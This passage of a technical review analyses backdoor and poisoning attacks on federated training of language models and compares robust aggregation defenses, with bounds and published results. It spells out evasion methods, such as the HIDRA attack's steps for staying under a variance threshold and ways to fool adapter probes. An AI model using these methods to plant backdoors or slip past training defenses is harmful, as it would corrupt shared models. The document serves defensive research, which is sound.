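Token counts still help show how much of a long run the experiments cover. At 1,024 samples of 2,048 tokens per step, 1,700 steps come to about 3.6 billion tokens. That is 1.2% of Pythia's own 300-billion-token run and 0.3% of the 1.1 trillion tokens used for Covenant-72B. If an attacker had left the Covenant-72B run halfway through, the backdoor would have had to survive about 550 billion more tokens, roughly 150 times as many as in the Pythia test.

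An attacker who can keep returning does not need such a durable backdoor. The ordinary Reddit backdoor had a lifespan of 11 rounds, so if the server selects a malicious client about once every ten rounds, the backdoor might last until the client is next selected. Planting it, however, took 40 consecutive rounds. If an attacker takes part in an open pretraining run until the last round, the backdoor only has to survive the later training that turns the model into an assistant.

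## What do billions of parameters do to robust aggregation?

An attacker who keeps returning to a training run has to get each malicious update past the server's aggregation rule. Several common rules have worst-case guarantees that weaken as the dimension $d$ of the updates grows, and a full update to a language model with 7 billion parameters has thousands of times as many values as the updates in most tests of these rules. However, the danger usually depends less on $d$ than on how much honest updates differ from each other and how many of them the server receives.

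### How small errors add up

Consider a single weight, and suppose the values that honest clients send for it have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Let $e$ be the malicious client share. A share $e$ of honest clients could plausibly send values as far as $\sigma/\sqrt{e}$ from the average, because this would contribute only $e \times (\sigma/\sqrt{e})^2 = \sigma^2$ to the variance. An attacker can therefore send such values too. A rule that looks only at this weight cannot reliably tell them from honest ones, so in the worst case its estimate is wrong by about

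$$e \times \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{e}} = \sqrt{e}\,\sigma$$

The attacker can do this to all $d$ weights at once. The length of the total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors:

$$\sqrt{d \times (\sqrt{e}\,\sigma)^2} = \sigma\sqrt{ed}$$

Zhu, Wang and colleagues note that the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean can both have an error of at least this order. So can the geometric median, which returns the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The worst case requires honest values with long tails. If the honest values follow a bell curve and 10% of clients are malicious, the median of one weight moves by about 0.14$\sigma$ instead of 0.32$\sigma$, but the total error still grows with $\sqrt{d}$.

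Krum, which selects updates by their distance from one another, has a related weakness. If honest updates vary independently in each of $d$ weights with standard deviation $\sigma$, two of them are typically $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ apart. A malicious update that matches the honest average except for a change of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ in one weight is equally far from a typical honest update. With a million weights, an attacker could therefore change one weight by 1,000 standard deviations without standing out by distance.

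Spectral filtering avoids the factor of $\sqrt{d}$ because it uses all the weights together. In the attack on every weight, the malicious updates all lie in the same direction from the honest average, at a distance of $\sigma\sqrt{d/e}$. Along that direction, they add about $d\sigma^2$ to a variance that would otherwise be about $\sigma^2$. With a million weights, the variance is about a million times higher than normal, and the filter removes the updates responsible. To stay hidden, the attacker must add no more than about $\sigma^2$ to the variance in any direction, which limits the total error to about $\sqrt{e}\,\sigma$.

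The table gives both errors as multiples of $\sigma$ for a malicious share of 10%, leaving out constant factors.

| Update | Values | Per-coordinate rules, $\sqrt{ed}$ | Spectral filtering, $\sqrt{e}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image model | 1 million | 316 | 0.32 |
| Rank-4 LoRA adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model | 2.1 million | About 460 | 0.32 |
| All weights of a 7-billion-parameter model | 7 billion | About 26,500 | 0.32 |

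The rank-4 adapter in the table changes the query and value matrices of Llama-2-7B, two of the matrices each layer uses to relate tokens to one another. The model has 32 layers, and each of these matrices is 4,096 by 4,096, so the adapter has 32 × 2 × 4 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 2,097,152 values. This is fewer than the 2018 image classifier has, though only tests on LoRA updates can show whether the defenses work as well. Larger adapters help less: a rank-16 adapter for all seven large matrices in each layer has about 40 million values and gives a factor of 2,000.

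### Why the spread matters more than the number of weights

The figure of 26,500 is a multiple of $\sigma$, and $\sigma$ is not the same in every model. A more general form of the per-coordinate error uses the covariance matrix of the honest updates, $\Sigma$, which describes how their values vary together:

$$\text{per-coordinate error} \sim \sqrt{e \, \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}, \qquad \text{filtering error} \sim \sqrt{e \, \lambda_{\max}(\Sigma)}$$

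The trace, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$, is the sum of the variances of all the weights, which equals the average squared distance between an honest update and the honest mean. The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma)$, is the variance in the direction where honest updates differ most. In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) prove a bound in terms of $\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma)$ for their own spectral filter and explain that the median and trimmed mean achieve only a bound in terms of $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$.

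The ratio of the two errors is the square root of the effective rank:

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma)}$$

If honest updates differ in only one direction, their effective rank $r$ is 1 and spectral filtering has no advantage in these bounds, even with billions of weights. If they differ equally in all directions, $r$ equals $d$ and the advantage is the full $\sqrt{d}$. A language model's updates could fall anywhere between these extremes.

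Choe and colleagues set clipping limits of 3.0 for the LSTM and 0.3 for the larger GPT-2, which shows how much the spread can differ between models. Suppose honest updates had about these lengths and consisted mostly of differences between clients. With 10% of clients malicious, the per-coordinate error would be about 0.95 for the LSTM and 0.095 for GPT-2. GPT-2's error would be smaller because its updates were shorter, which may be due to its pretraining rather than its size.

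How harmful an error is also depends on how much honest clients agree. Suppose every honest update has a shared part of length 1 and an individual part of length 3. With 10% of clients malicious, a per-coordinate rule could be off by about √0.1 × 3 = 0.95, almost enough to cancel the shared part. If the individual parts are spread evenly over 100 directions, each direction has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the error under spectral filtering is only about √0.1 × 0.3 = 0.095.

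The effective rank describes how clients' updates differ from each other. It could be large even though LoRA works at low rank, because LoRA's success shows only that a useful change to a weight matrix can have a simple form. Clients with low-rank adapters could still disagree in many directions. A developer can measure the effective rank in a trial run with trusted clients, using only the inner products between their updates.

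### An attack on filters that work in chunks

Exact spectral filtering is too slow for large updates. For an update of $d$ values, the usual exact way to find the direction of greatest variance uses a $d \times d$ covariance matrix and takes time proportional to $d^3$. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, estimate that this takes about 150 seconds on one processor core when $d$ is 10,000. With cubic growth, a million values would take almost five years. Practical versions have therefore split each update into chunks of 1,000 values and filtered each chunk separately.

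Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack called HIDRA to exploit these chunks. For each chunk, the attacker does the following:

1. It calculates the average of the honest updates.
2. It starts from this average and moves in the opposite direction to the one in which honest training is going.
3. It stops just before the variance reaches the level at which the filter would start removing updates.
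4. It sends the resulting values from every malicious client.

The filter has to tolerate more variance than honest updates normally show, or it would discard honest clients. The implementation that Choudhary and colleagues attacked set its threshold at about 4.5 times the estimated honest variance. By their formula, an attacker who controls 20% of clients can shift the average of each chunk by about 0.9 standard deviations.

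Each shift is small, but the errors in separate chunks add up in the same way as the errors in separate weights. With 1,000 values per chunk, the total error is $\sqrt{d/1000}$ times the error in one chunk, or about 41 times for a model with 1.7 million parameters and 2,650 times for one with 7 billion. Chunking therefore brings back the growth with $\sqrt{d}$ that spectral filtering was meant to avoid.

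Choudhary and colleagues tested HIDRA on small image models with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. All clients had similar data. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for an attacker that knew all the honest updates and for one that knew only what its own clients would have sent.

| Dataset | Parameters | Attacker knows all updates | Attacker knows only its own |
|---|---|---|---|
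| MNIST | 320,000 | 87 | 86 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 320,000 | 70 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 62 | 26 |

In several of these tests, accuracy fell from over 80% to below 10%. Earlier attacks lowered it by less than 5 points in the same setup. HIDRA also worked with fewer malicious clients in some cases, lowering accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by 74 points when 5% of clients were malicious.

These models are thousands of times smaller than a 7-billion-parameter language model, so chunked filtering can fail well below that size. But the experiments do not show that unchunked filters fail. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that HIDRA is not stealthy and that a purpose-built defense could detect it.

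### Filtering whole updates

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the computational problem is fundamental. They prove that, for certain sets of updates, a rule with a dimension-free guarantee can also be used to find the approximate direction of greatest variance with little extra work, so it cannot be much faster than the best method for finding that direction. However, they note that approximate methods take time proportional to about $n^2 d$ for $n$ clients, which is far less than $d^3$ when $n$ is small.

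An exact calculation is also possible with this much computation, because $n$ updates can differ from their average in at most $n - 1$ directions. Let $X$ be a table with one row per client, containing that client's update minus the average. The covariance matrix, $X^{\top}X/n$, has $d \times d$ entries. The smaller matrix $XX^{\top}/n$ has only $n \times n$ entries and the same nonzero eigenvalues. It also determines how far each client's update lies from the average along the direction of greatest variance, which is all a filter needs.

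Computing the small matrix for 20 clients and 7 billion values takes about 2.8 trillion multiplications, roughly as much arithmetic as training the model on 130 tokens. The server can still read the updates in pieces to save memory, as long as it adds up the results from every piece before filtering. A server with enough compute for Multi-Krum's pairwise comparisons also has enough for this calculation.

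The power method, which Allouah and colleagues use, suits larger federations because the computation in each step grows in proportion to the number of clients instead of its square. It repeatedly multiplies a trial direction by the updates until it settles on the direction of greatest variance. They tested their filter on an image model with 431,080 parameters. When five of 15 clients were malicious and used mislabeled digits, the model reached about 90% accuracy with the filter and little more than 50% with the median or trimmed mean. The training included random noise for privacy, which spreads over all weights and may have widened the gap.

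Lee, Kolluri and colleagues developed the RandEigen filter in response to HIDRA (*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, 2025). It replaces each update with a much shorter list of random combinations of its values, which approximately preserves the distances between updates. For BERT, which they describe as having about 134 million parameters, the list has about 1,900 entries. RandEigen then filters whole updates until the largest variance stops changing, so it has neither the separate chunks nor the fixed threshold that HIDRA exploits.

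Lee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether film reviews were positive, with four of 20 clients malicious. Under the HIDRA attack, accuracy was 92.66% with RandEigen and 43.66% with chunked filtering, which is worse than the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. Without an attack, RandEigen reached 92.47%, about 2 points below plain averaging.

They also tested a backdoor attack in the same setup. Its success rate was 100% under plain averaging, 6.58% with RandEigen and 9.12% with chunked filtering, so chunking is a serious weakness against HIDRA but not against every attack. Lee and colleagues warn that their defense does not cover attacks that barely shift the average at each step.

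These results show that a spectral filter can work on a language model with more than 100 million parameters, but the fine-tuning lasted only 20 steps. The speed comparison on BERT is also doubtful. Under the HIDRA attack, Lee and colleagues report 37.47 seconds per step for chunked filtering on BERT and exactly the same time on an MNIST model about 500 times smaller. BERT has about 500 times as many chunks, so it should take much longer.

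RandEigen's proven guarantee is also weaker than "dimension-free" might suggest. It covers only malicious shares below one-twelfth, which allows one malicious client out of 20. The bound multiplies the honest standard deviation by $\sqrt{20}(2/e + 2)$, where $e$ is the malicious share, so it gets looser as that share falls. With 1% of clients malicious, the factor is about 900. Leaving out constants, $\sqrt{ed}$ exceeds this only when $d$, the number of values in an update, is more than 80 million.

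### What a few clients cannot reveal

A server with few clients can run a spectral filter with little compute, but it cannot measure much of the honest variation in billions of dimensions. The updates of $m$ honest clients differ from their average in at most $m - 1$ directions, so the effective rank that the server could observe is at most $m - 1$, however large the model is. With 18 honest clients and two malicious ones, the per-coordinate error in the bounds above is at most √17 (about four) times the filtering error. The earlier comparison between 26,500 and 0.32 assumes enough clients to measure the spread in all 7 billion directions.

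With so few clients, the dimension also reappears in the filtering error. Suppose honest updates vary equally and independently in every weight. The server sees all this variation squeezed into 17 directions, so the variance in each is about $d\sigma^2/m$ instead of $\sigma^2$. The filter has to tolerate it, which gives the attacker more room:

$$\text{filtering error} \sim \sigma\sqrt{\frac{ed}{m}}$$

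For 7 billion weights and a malicious share of 10%, this is about 6,200$\sigma$. The filter's guarantee is still independent of the dimension relative to the variance that the server observes, but that variance grows with the dimension.

Ordinary sampling error is large too. Even without an attacker, the average of 18 honest updates differs from the average over an unlimited number of such clients by about

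$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} \approx 19{,}700\,\sigma$$

The worst-case error of a per-coordinate rule, 26,500$\sigma$, is only about a third larger. No filter can remove the sampling error, because it comes from having too few honest updates. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) proves that several existing filters come close to the smallest possible sampling error, at least in theory. More data per client would help by reducing $\sigma$, the noise in each honest update.

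An attack the same size as the sampling error can still do much more damage, because random errors point in different directions from round to round and partly cancel out, while an attacker can push in the same direction every time. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that no rule that ignores earlier rounds, such as the median, the trimmed mean or Krum, can fully eliminate the resulting error, even on simple problems.

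Their remedy is momentum on each client, which means the client sends a running average of its recent gradients. This cancels much of the noise in honest clients' gradients and makes a persistent malicious push easier to detect. Averaging over about ten rounds cuts the variance of the honest gradients to roughly a tenth. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, momentum generally improved every aggregation rule. Momentum suits open pretraining runs better than phone federations, because phones take part too rarely to have recent gradients to average.

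Karimireddy and colleagues also found that some robust rules can fail without any attacker. They trained a model on a set of digits in which one digit made up about half of the data and another about a quarter. With a median-based rule, the model learned only these two digits, because the rule treated updates from the rarer ones as outliers. They warn that language tasks often produce gradients with similarly long tails. A median could therefore harm a language model of any size by discarding what it should learn from rare text.

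### Guarantees that do not depend on the dimension

A bound on the error in one round does not show how good the final model will be. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, connect the two by treating the output of a robust rule as a gradient with a limited error. They can then apply existing results about training with inaccurate gradients. With $f$ malicious clients out of $n$ and the filter by Allouah and colleagues, the final error in the loss is at most of the order

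$$\frac{f}{n - 2f} \times \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\mu}$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance of honest clients' gradients at the best possible model, and $\mu$ measures how steeply the loss curves upward around that model. For rules such as the median, the trace of that covariance replaces $\lambda_{\max}$. Gaucher and colleagues say the improvement can be a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ when honest gradients vary almost equally in all directions.

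The result shows that robust training can avoid growth with the dimension. But the guarantee requires a strongly convex loss, which curves upward in every direction. The almost flat directions that Halder and colleagues found in a language model would bring $\mu$ close to zero and make the bound useless.

Some error remains even under ideal conditions. Gaucher and colleagues cite $1/(2 + B^2)$ as the limit on the share of malicious clients that any method can tolerate, where $B$ measures how much the differences between honest gradients grow with the size of their average. The limit is one-half when $B^2$ is 0 and one-fifth when $B^2$ is 3, regardless of the number of weights.

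### What norm clipping depends on

Norm clipping limits each update's length to $M$, so if the server weights clients equally, a malicious share $e$ of them contributes at most $eM$ to the average. This bound doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters $d$, but the choice of $M$ can. To leave most honest updates intact, the server has to set $M$ near their typical length. If honest updates vary by $\sigma$ in each parameter, that length is at least about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so the bound on the attacker's contribution grows with $\sqrt{d}$. The bound need not grow if the changes to each parameter are proportionally smaller in larger models.

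Karimireddy and colleagues proposed centered clipping, which limits each update's distance from an estimate of the average, such as the previous round's result. Measuring from this estimate removes what honest updates have in common, so the server can use a tighter limit. Their guarantee has no explicit $d$, but it depends on the average squared distance between two honest updates, which is twice the trace. It therefore depends on the total honest spread, as the per-coordinate rules do.

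Limiting the attacker's contribution helps only if the honest contribution is larger. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) shows how this can fail in high dimensions. If honest gradients point in nearly random directions, each has only a small component in the direction that would improve the model. After clipping, their average has length at most about $12M/\sqrt{d}$. Malicious gradients can all point the same way, so averaging does not shrink them.

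For linear and logistic regression, Hoang proves that an attacker can then make training stop at any model it chooses once

$$d \geq 169\left(\frac{H}{P}\right)^2$$

where $H$ and $P$ are the numbers of honest and poisoned samples. When 10% of the samples are poisoned, the threshold is about 13,700 weights. The result also holds for the geometric median, and it requires honest inputs to vary equally in all directions and a large number of honest samples.

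In Hoang's setting, the server clips the gradient of each sample separately, whereas a federated client first combines many samples into one update. Combining samples cancels much of the noise and makes their shared direction clearer. By the same rough reasoning, averaging 1,000 independent samples per client would raise the threshold about a thousandfold, to 14 million weights. The rank-4 adapter would fall below that threshold, and a full update to a 7-billion-parameter model would be far above it. But the gradients of language models may not vary equally in all directions, so this estimate is not enough to determine the size at which clipping would fail in practice.

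## Do defenses built on small models protect federated language models?

Error bounds describe the worst an attacker could do, so a group of hospitals cannot use them to predict whether Krum would stop a particular backdoor in their shared language model. Several teams have tested defenses directly on models with billions of parameters. Their results seem to conflict, in large part because the teams set up their federations differently.

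### A poisoned minority among similar clients

The best results for older defenses come from Zhao and colleagues' tests in their federation of ten honest clients, some of which held poisoned data. They tested Krum and two newer methods, FreqFed and FoundationFL. FreqFed treats each update as a signal, keeps its low-frequency part, groups similar updates and averages the largest group. FoundationFL adds synthetic updates made by the server, then applies a rule such as the median to the whole set.

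When fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data, Krum and FreqFed kept the attack success rate close to zero but lowered ordinary accuracy by 1% to 2%. FoundationFL helped little. All three failed once most clients had poisoned data. Without a defense, the backdoor hardly worked with one poisoned client but worked more than 60% of the time with four, so Krum and FreqFed stopped an attack that would otherwise have often succeeded.

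All the clients had similar data, which suits Krum. Suppose three of ten clients are affected and the server sets Krum to expect three malicious updates, so that only the five nearest neighbors count toward each update's score. Let the squared distance be 0.1 between two clean updates or two poisoned ones, and 0.5 between a clean and a poisoned one:

- A clean update scores 5 × 0.1 = 0.5.
- A poisoned update has only two others like it, so it scores 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.7.

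Krum therefore keeps a clean update. With seven affected clients the scores swap, and Krum picks a poisoned update.

### Less favorable results

Older defenses did much worse in other studies. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) concludes that traditional statistical defenses fail on LoRA updates. In the *FedGraph* experiments, a backdoor was about as strong under FreqFed as under plain averaging. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up to the first study, found that Krum and FreqFed usually fail when every client has some poisoned data. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studied a federation with no central server.

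The table compares selected results. Each arrow runs from the figure without a defense to the figure with one.

| Study | Model | Clients | Malicious or affected clients | Defense | Attack success | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B | 10 | 40% affected | Krum or FreqFed | Over 60% → near 0% | 1% to 2% lower |
| Tao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 10, 3 per round | 30% malicious | Multi-Krum | 85% → 79% | 3.18 → 2.96 |
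| Tao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 10, 3 per round | 30% malicious | Safe-FedLLM | 85% → 23% | 3.18 → 3.20 |
| Tao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 10, 3 per round | 30% malicious | Multi-Krum | 56% → 41% | 5.15 → 5.16 |
| Tao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 10, 3 per round | 30% malicious | Safe-FedLLM | 56% → 3% | 5.15 → 5.17 |
| *FedGraph* | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10 | 40% malicious | FreqFed | 68% → 72% | Unclear |
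| *FedGraph* | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10 | 40% malicious | FedGraph | 68% → 0% | Unclear |
| *ProtegoFed* | Vicuna-7B | 25 | 100% affected | Krum | 98% → 97% | 46.4% → 45.3% |
| *ProtegoFed* | Vicuna-7B | 25 | 100% affected | ProtegoFed | 98% → 0% | 46.4% → 45.4% |
| Biswas and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qwen3-8B | 16 | 6% malicious | CHORUS | 48–63% → at most 2.2% | Almost as good as removing exactly the attacker |

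The FedGraph rows average results over five kinds of trigger for a backdoor that makes the model insult the user. In the rows for Tao and colleagues, malicious clients trained the model to answer harmful requests without any trigger, so the attack is not a backdoor. "Attack success" in these rows is the share of answers that a safety classifier did not judge safe. Even without malicious clients, this share was 24% for the Llama model and 4% for the Qwen model. The performance figures in these rows are grades out of ten from another language model.

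### When the server sees only three updates

Tao and colleagues used ten clients, three of them malicious, but the server drew only three clients per round. On average, about 71% of such rounds include at least one malicious client, and about 18% have a malicious majority. Krum's guarantee covers one malicious client only if the server receives at least five updates. A rule that relies on most updates being honest cannot work when two of the three are malicious.

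The failures therefore reflect the size of the rounds as well as the use of LoRA. They were also less general than the conclusion suggests. With Llama, the older defenses made little difference, and some made the model slightly less safe. With Qwen, Multi-Krum and two other older defenses improved safety in all four combinations of datasets. In one combination, DnC, a form of spectral filtering, cut unsafe answers to 33%, while two of the three versions of Safe-FedLLM reduced them only to 42% and 43%.

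Safe-FedLLM judges each client's update by itself, so it does not need many updates to compare:

1. Before federated training starts, the defender simulates clients that train on ordinary conversations and clients that train on harmful ones. It records how each changes the $B$ matrices of the adapters in the model's first layer.
2. It scales each recorded change to length 1 and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two kinds apart.
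3. During federated training, the probe gives the changes from each real client a score
$$s = \sigma(a^{\top}x + c)$$
where $x$ is the scaled change, $a$ and $c$ are the probe's fitted values, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 or more counts as malicious.
4. The server uses the scores to reduce the weight of suspicious clients in the average. If nearly all clients in a round look suspicious, it skips the round.

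One version of the defense scores the adapter after every local training step, and another scores only the final update. Both became less precise during training because the shared model changed and clients' updates no longer resembled the ones the probe had learned from. Tao and colleagues therefore fix each client's weight after 20 of the 100 rounds. A client that behaved well for 20 rounds could then attack with its full weight, a case they did not test. In a run as long as Covenant-72B's, 20 rounds would be less than 1% of training.

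The third version, used in the table, avoids most of this drift. Each client also trains a "shadow" adapter, separate from the shared model and used only for inspection. In the tests with 30% malicious clients, this version flagged every malicious client and no honest ones. But it doubled the memory used for training, from 20.6 to 41.2 GB. It also relies on clients to train the shadow adapter honestly, and a client that controls its own software could train it on clean data instead.

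Tao and colleagues warn that drift over long runs may make a fixed probe unreliable. They add that the probe may need retraining for each base model, and that all clients must start from the same random adapter values used to produce the probe's training data. The probe was trained on different samples from the same datasets the attackers used, so its accuracy against an unfamiliar attack is unknown.

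### When malicious updates agree more than honest ones

In the FedGraph experiments, all ten clients took part in every round, so small rounds cannot explain why FreqFed failed. It caught only 23% of malicious clients and wrongly excluded 52% of honest ones. FLAME, which groups updates by direction, clips those it keeps and adds noise, did about as badly. It caught 19% of malicious clients across the five triggers and excluded 50% of honest ones. (The paper prints an average of 15.94%, which seems to leave out one trigger.)

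The FedGraph team argues that honest clients' updates point in many directions, while malicious clients send similar updates because they share a goal. A defense that looks for a tight group of updates can then mistake the attackers for the honest clients.

The earlier Krum example shows how this can happen. Suppose the three malicious updates are still 0.1 apart in squared distance, but every other pair is 2 apart, as two updates of length 1 at right angles would be. An honest update now scores 5 × 2 = 10, and a malicious one scores 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 2 = 6.2. Krum picks a malicious update because its score is lower, although only three of the ten clients are malicious.

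The difference in client data is probably the main reason FreqFed worked in Zhao and colleagues' study and failed in the FedGraph experiments. Zhao and colleagues gave all clients similar data. In the FedGraph experiments, clients' texts differed in length, and the insult task had only 1,000 training samples, or about 100 per client if the team divided them among the ten clients. Small, dissimilar datasets make honest updates more scattered. The malicious clients in the FedGraph experiments also poisoned half of their data instead of a tenth, and the learning rate was ten times higher. Nobody has changed these conditions one at a time, so it is not certain which of them made FreqFed fail.

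FedGraph compares clients by their relationships with one another:

1. The server measures the cosine similarity of each pair of updates, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It links two clients if their similarity is above 0.8.
2. It describes each client with three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two other clients, and how close it is to all the others in the network of links.
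3. A clustering algorithm looks for a group of clients with similar numbers. The group must include more than half of the clients.
4. The server ignores every client outside the group and averages the rest.

In one published example of FedGraph, the four malicious clients were all linked to one another, and the six honest clients had no links. Having no links made the honest clients alike, so they formed the required group of six and FedGraph kept them. In a second example, the six honest clients were all linked to one another. FedGraph kept them again, this time because they were the larger of two groups that each agreed internally. So FedGraph can use excessive agreement as a clue, but it still depends on an honest majority.

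The design also explains why lone attackers are hard to find. A single malicious client has no accomplices to agree with, so among scattered honest clients it looks like another unlinked client. FedGraph caught lone attackers only 30% to 40% of the time. These misses matter less because a lone attacker's backdoor worked only about 10% of the time under plain averaging. FedGraph did worse against three attackers using a date as the trigger. It caught 17% of them, and the backdoor worked 34% of the time, compared with 31% under plain averaging.

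FedGraph's effect on ordinary performance is hard to judge. The reported perplexity was 353 with FedGraph and about 256,000 with plain averaging. Guessing at random among Llama-2's 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000, so either the models were badly damaged or something was wrong with the measurement.

### When every client has some poison

Krum and FreqFed are designed to pick out clean updates, but there may be none if all clients collect their data from the same contaminated sources. In the ProtegoFed experiments, 10% of the data in each of 25 clients was poisoned. In most of the 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, the older aggregation rules left the backdoor nearly as effective as plain averaging did.

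ProtegoFed cleans the data at the clients before training starts:

1. Each client calculates how each of its samples would change one $B$ matrix in the model's last layer. It converts the result into frequencies, much as image compression does. Poisoned samples tend to look different in this form because they all teach the model the same response.
2. The client sorts its samples into groups and sends the server the average of the largest group. It does not send the samples themselves.
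3. The server groups these averages, discards those that differ from the majority, and sends the clients an average of the rest as a reference point.
4. Each client adds the reference point to its own data, groups the samples again, and keeps only those in the same group as the reference point.

The reference point helps clients whose data is mostly poisoned, since their largest group of samples is the poisoned one. When the data was divided most unevenly, clients found nearly all of the poisoned samples with the reference point, but only about half without it.

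In the main tests, ProtegoFed found 92% to 100% of the poisoned samples and reduced the attack success rate to zero. It did so for nine models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The cleaning took about 13 seconds, or 1% of the training time, and on data with no poison it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

This defense depends on clients cleaning their data honestly. When 40% of the clients were malicious and skipped the cleaning, the backdoor worked 40% of the time. Adding FreqFed at the server reduced this to zero, but the honest clients had similar data, the condition in which FreqFed had worked before.

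Every attack in the main tests taught the model to add one fixed sentence to its answers. The ProtegoFed team also tried four different sentences for one trigger, to see whether more varied responses could evade the defense. ProtegoFed then found only 62% of the poisoned samples, but the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time even without a defense. The team argues that a backdoor therefore cannot be both varied and effective. The language-switching backdoor of Souly and colleagues is a counterexample, because it produced different German text for each input and still worked more than 80% of the time. ProtegoFed needs testing against that kind of backdoor.

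### Testing what an adapter does

A defense can also check an adapter by questioning the language model directly, without comparing the adapter's weights. Biswas and colleagues did this in CHORUS, a defense for federations in which 16 participants exchange adapters with their neighbors instead of a server. The attacker's backdoor made the model refuse any request containing a trigger.

A participant that receives an adapter does not know the trigger, so it makes one up. It shows the adapter an example in which a request containing the made-up word gets a refusal, then sends another request containing that word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal much more readily than a clean one. Everyone who received the adapter runs this test and votes on whether to reject it. A second test looks for a refusal sentence that the adapter seems to have memorized. In the main setting, the first test alone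 missed 10% of the attacker's adapters and the second alone missed 8%, but together they missed none.

CHORUS rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. AlignIns, a recent detector that compares the signs and directions of updates, rejected more than a third of them and still missed up to a quarter of the attacker's adapters. This suggests that testing an adapter's behavior can work better than looking for unusual numbers in its update. But both CHORUS tests check for refusals, so detecting other backdoors, such as one that inserts insecure code, would require a different test.

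### Averaging the two LoRA matrices separately

Federated LoRA has a complication that the small experiments lacked. Each client's adapter changes the model by the product $BA$, but servers commonly average the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately. Multiplying these averages generally does not give the average of the clients' $BA$ products.

Suppose two honest clients adapt a single weight, so that each matrix is just one number:

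| | $B$ | $A$ | Change to the weight, $BA$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Client 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Separate averages | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Both clients want to raise the weight by 3, but the server raises it by 4. Multiplying out the averages shows where the extra 1 comes from:

$$\frac{B_1 + B_2}{2} \cdot \frac{A_1 + A_2}{2} = \frac{B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1}{4}$$

The last two terms combine one client's $B$ with the other's $A$, a pairing neither client trained. *PreLort* (2026) describes these cross-client terms for any number of clients. For two clients, the average of the products differs from the product of the averages by $\tfrac{1}{4}(B_1 - B_2)(A_1 - A_2)$, so the error disappears if both clients have the same $A$ or the same $B$. *CFLoRA* (2026) reports that the error builds up over rounds and may grow when clients take more local steps, because their matrices drift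 further apart.

The mismatch creates problems for defenses too. The two clients in the example request exactly the same change, but a rule that compares their matrices would find them different. Defenses can also miss a harmful update. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, show that both matrices can look normal while their product is harmful, so servers that only check the matrices separately can miss the harm. They suggest checking the product as well, which takes extra computation.

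Rules based on distances can require little extra computation. The inner product of two adapters' changes, $B_1A_1$ and $B_2A_2$, equals the trace of $(B_1^{\top}B_2)(A_2A_1^{\top})$. Both factors are $r \times r$ matrices, where $r$ is the adapter's rank, so the server can measure distances between the products without computing them in full. The coordinate-wise median has no such shortcut because it needs every value of every product.

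In *FedEx-LoRA* (2024), the server still averages the two matrices separately, but it corrects the result by adding the leftover error to the model's frozen weights. In the example, it would subtract 1 from the frozen weight, so the total change would be 3. The average is then exact, but every client still has its full influence on it, so a server that faces malicious clients would also need a robust rule.

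### Small adapters, few clients and short runs

All the backdoor tests in the table used adapters, and none had more than 25 clients. FedGraph's adapters had 16.8 million values, and Tao and colleagues' had 3.4 million. These experiments therefore hardly test whether defenses fail when an update has billions of values. Newer proposals, such as *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026), also freeze the main model and train adapters.

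The runs were also short, at 100 rounds or fewer in the four studies with a central server. The FedGraph paper reports 20 rounds in one place and 10 in another. In one experiment by Biswas and colleagues with no defense in place, the backdoor's success rate stayed close to that of an attack-free run for the first 12 rounds, then climbed to as much as 78% in the worst-affected participant. Any defense would therefore have looked successful in a ten-round test of that attack.

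Most of the attacks were also weak tests of the defenses. In the first study by Zhao and colleagues and the main ProtegoFed tests, the attackers did not try to disguise their updates from the server. A malicious client that knew the defense could make its update look like an honest client's, as the strongest attackers in the small-model studies did.

SENTINEL and *FedLNS* address settings closer to pretraining, but their tests did not include backdoors. In the FedLNS experiments, clients trained language models from scratch and sent full updates. The server checks only changes to the normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the model, and compares them with each client's latest recorded changes. When 40% of clients trained on wrong target words, the defense achieved lower perplexity than all six alternatives on all three types of model tested. But the attackers did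 not try to imitate honest changes in those layers, and each had a single fixed identity, which cannot be assumed in an open training run.
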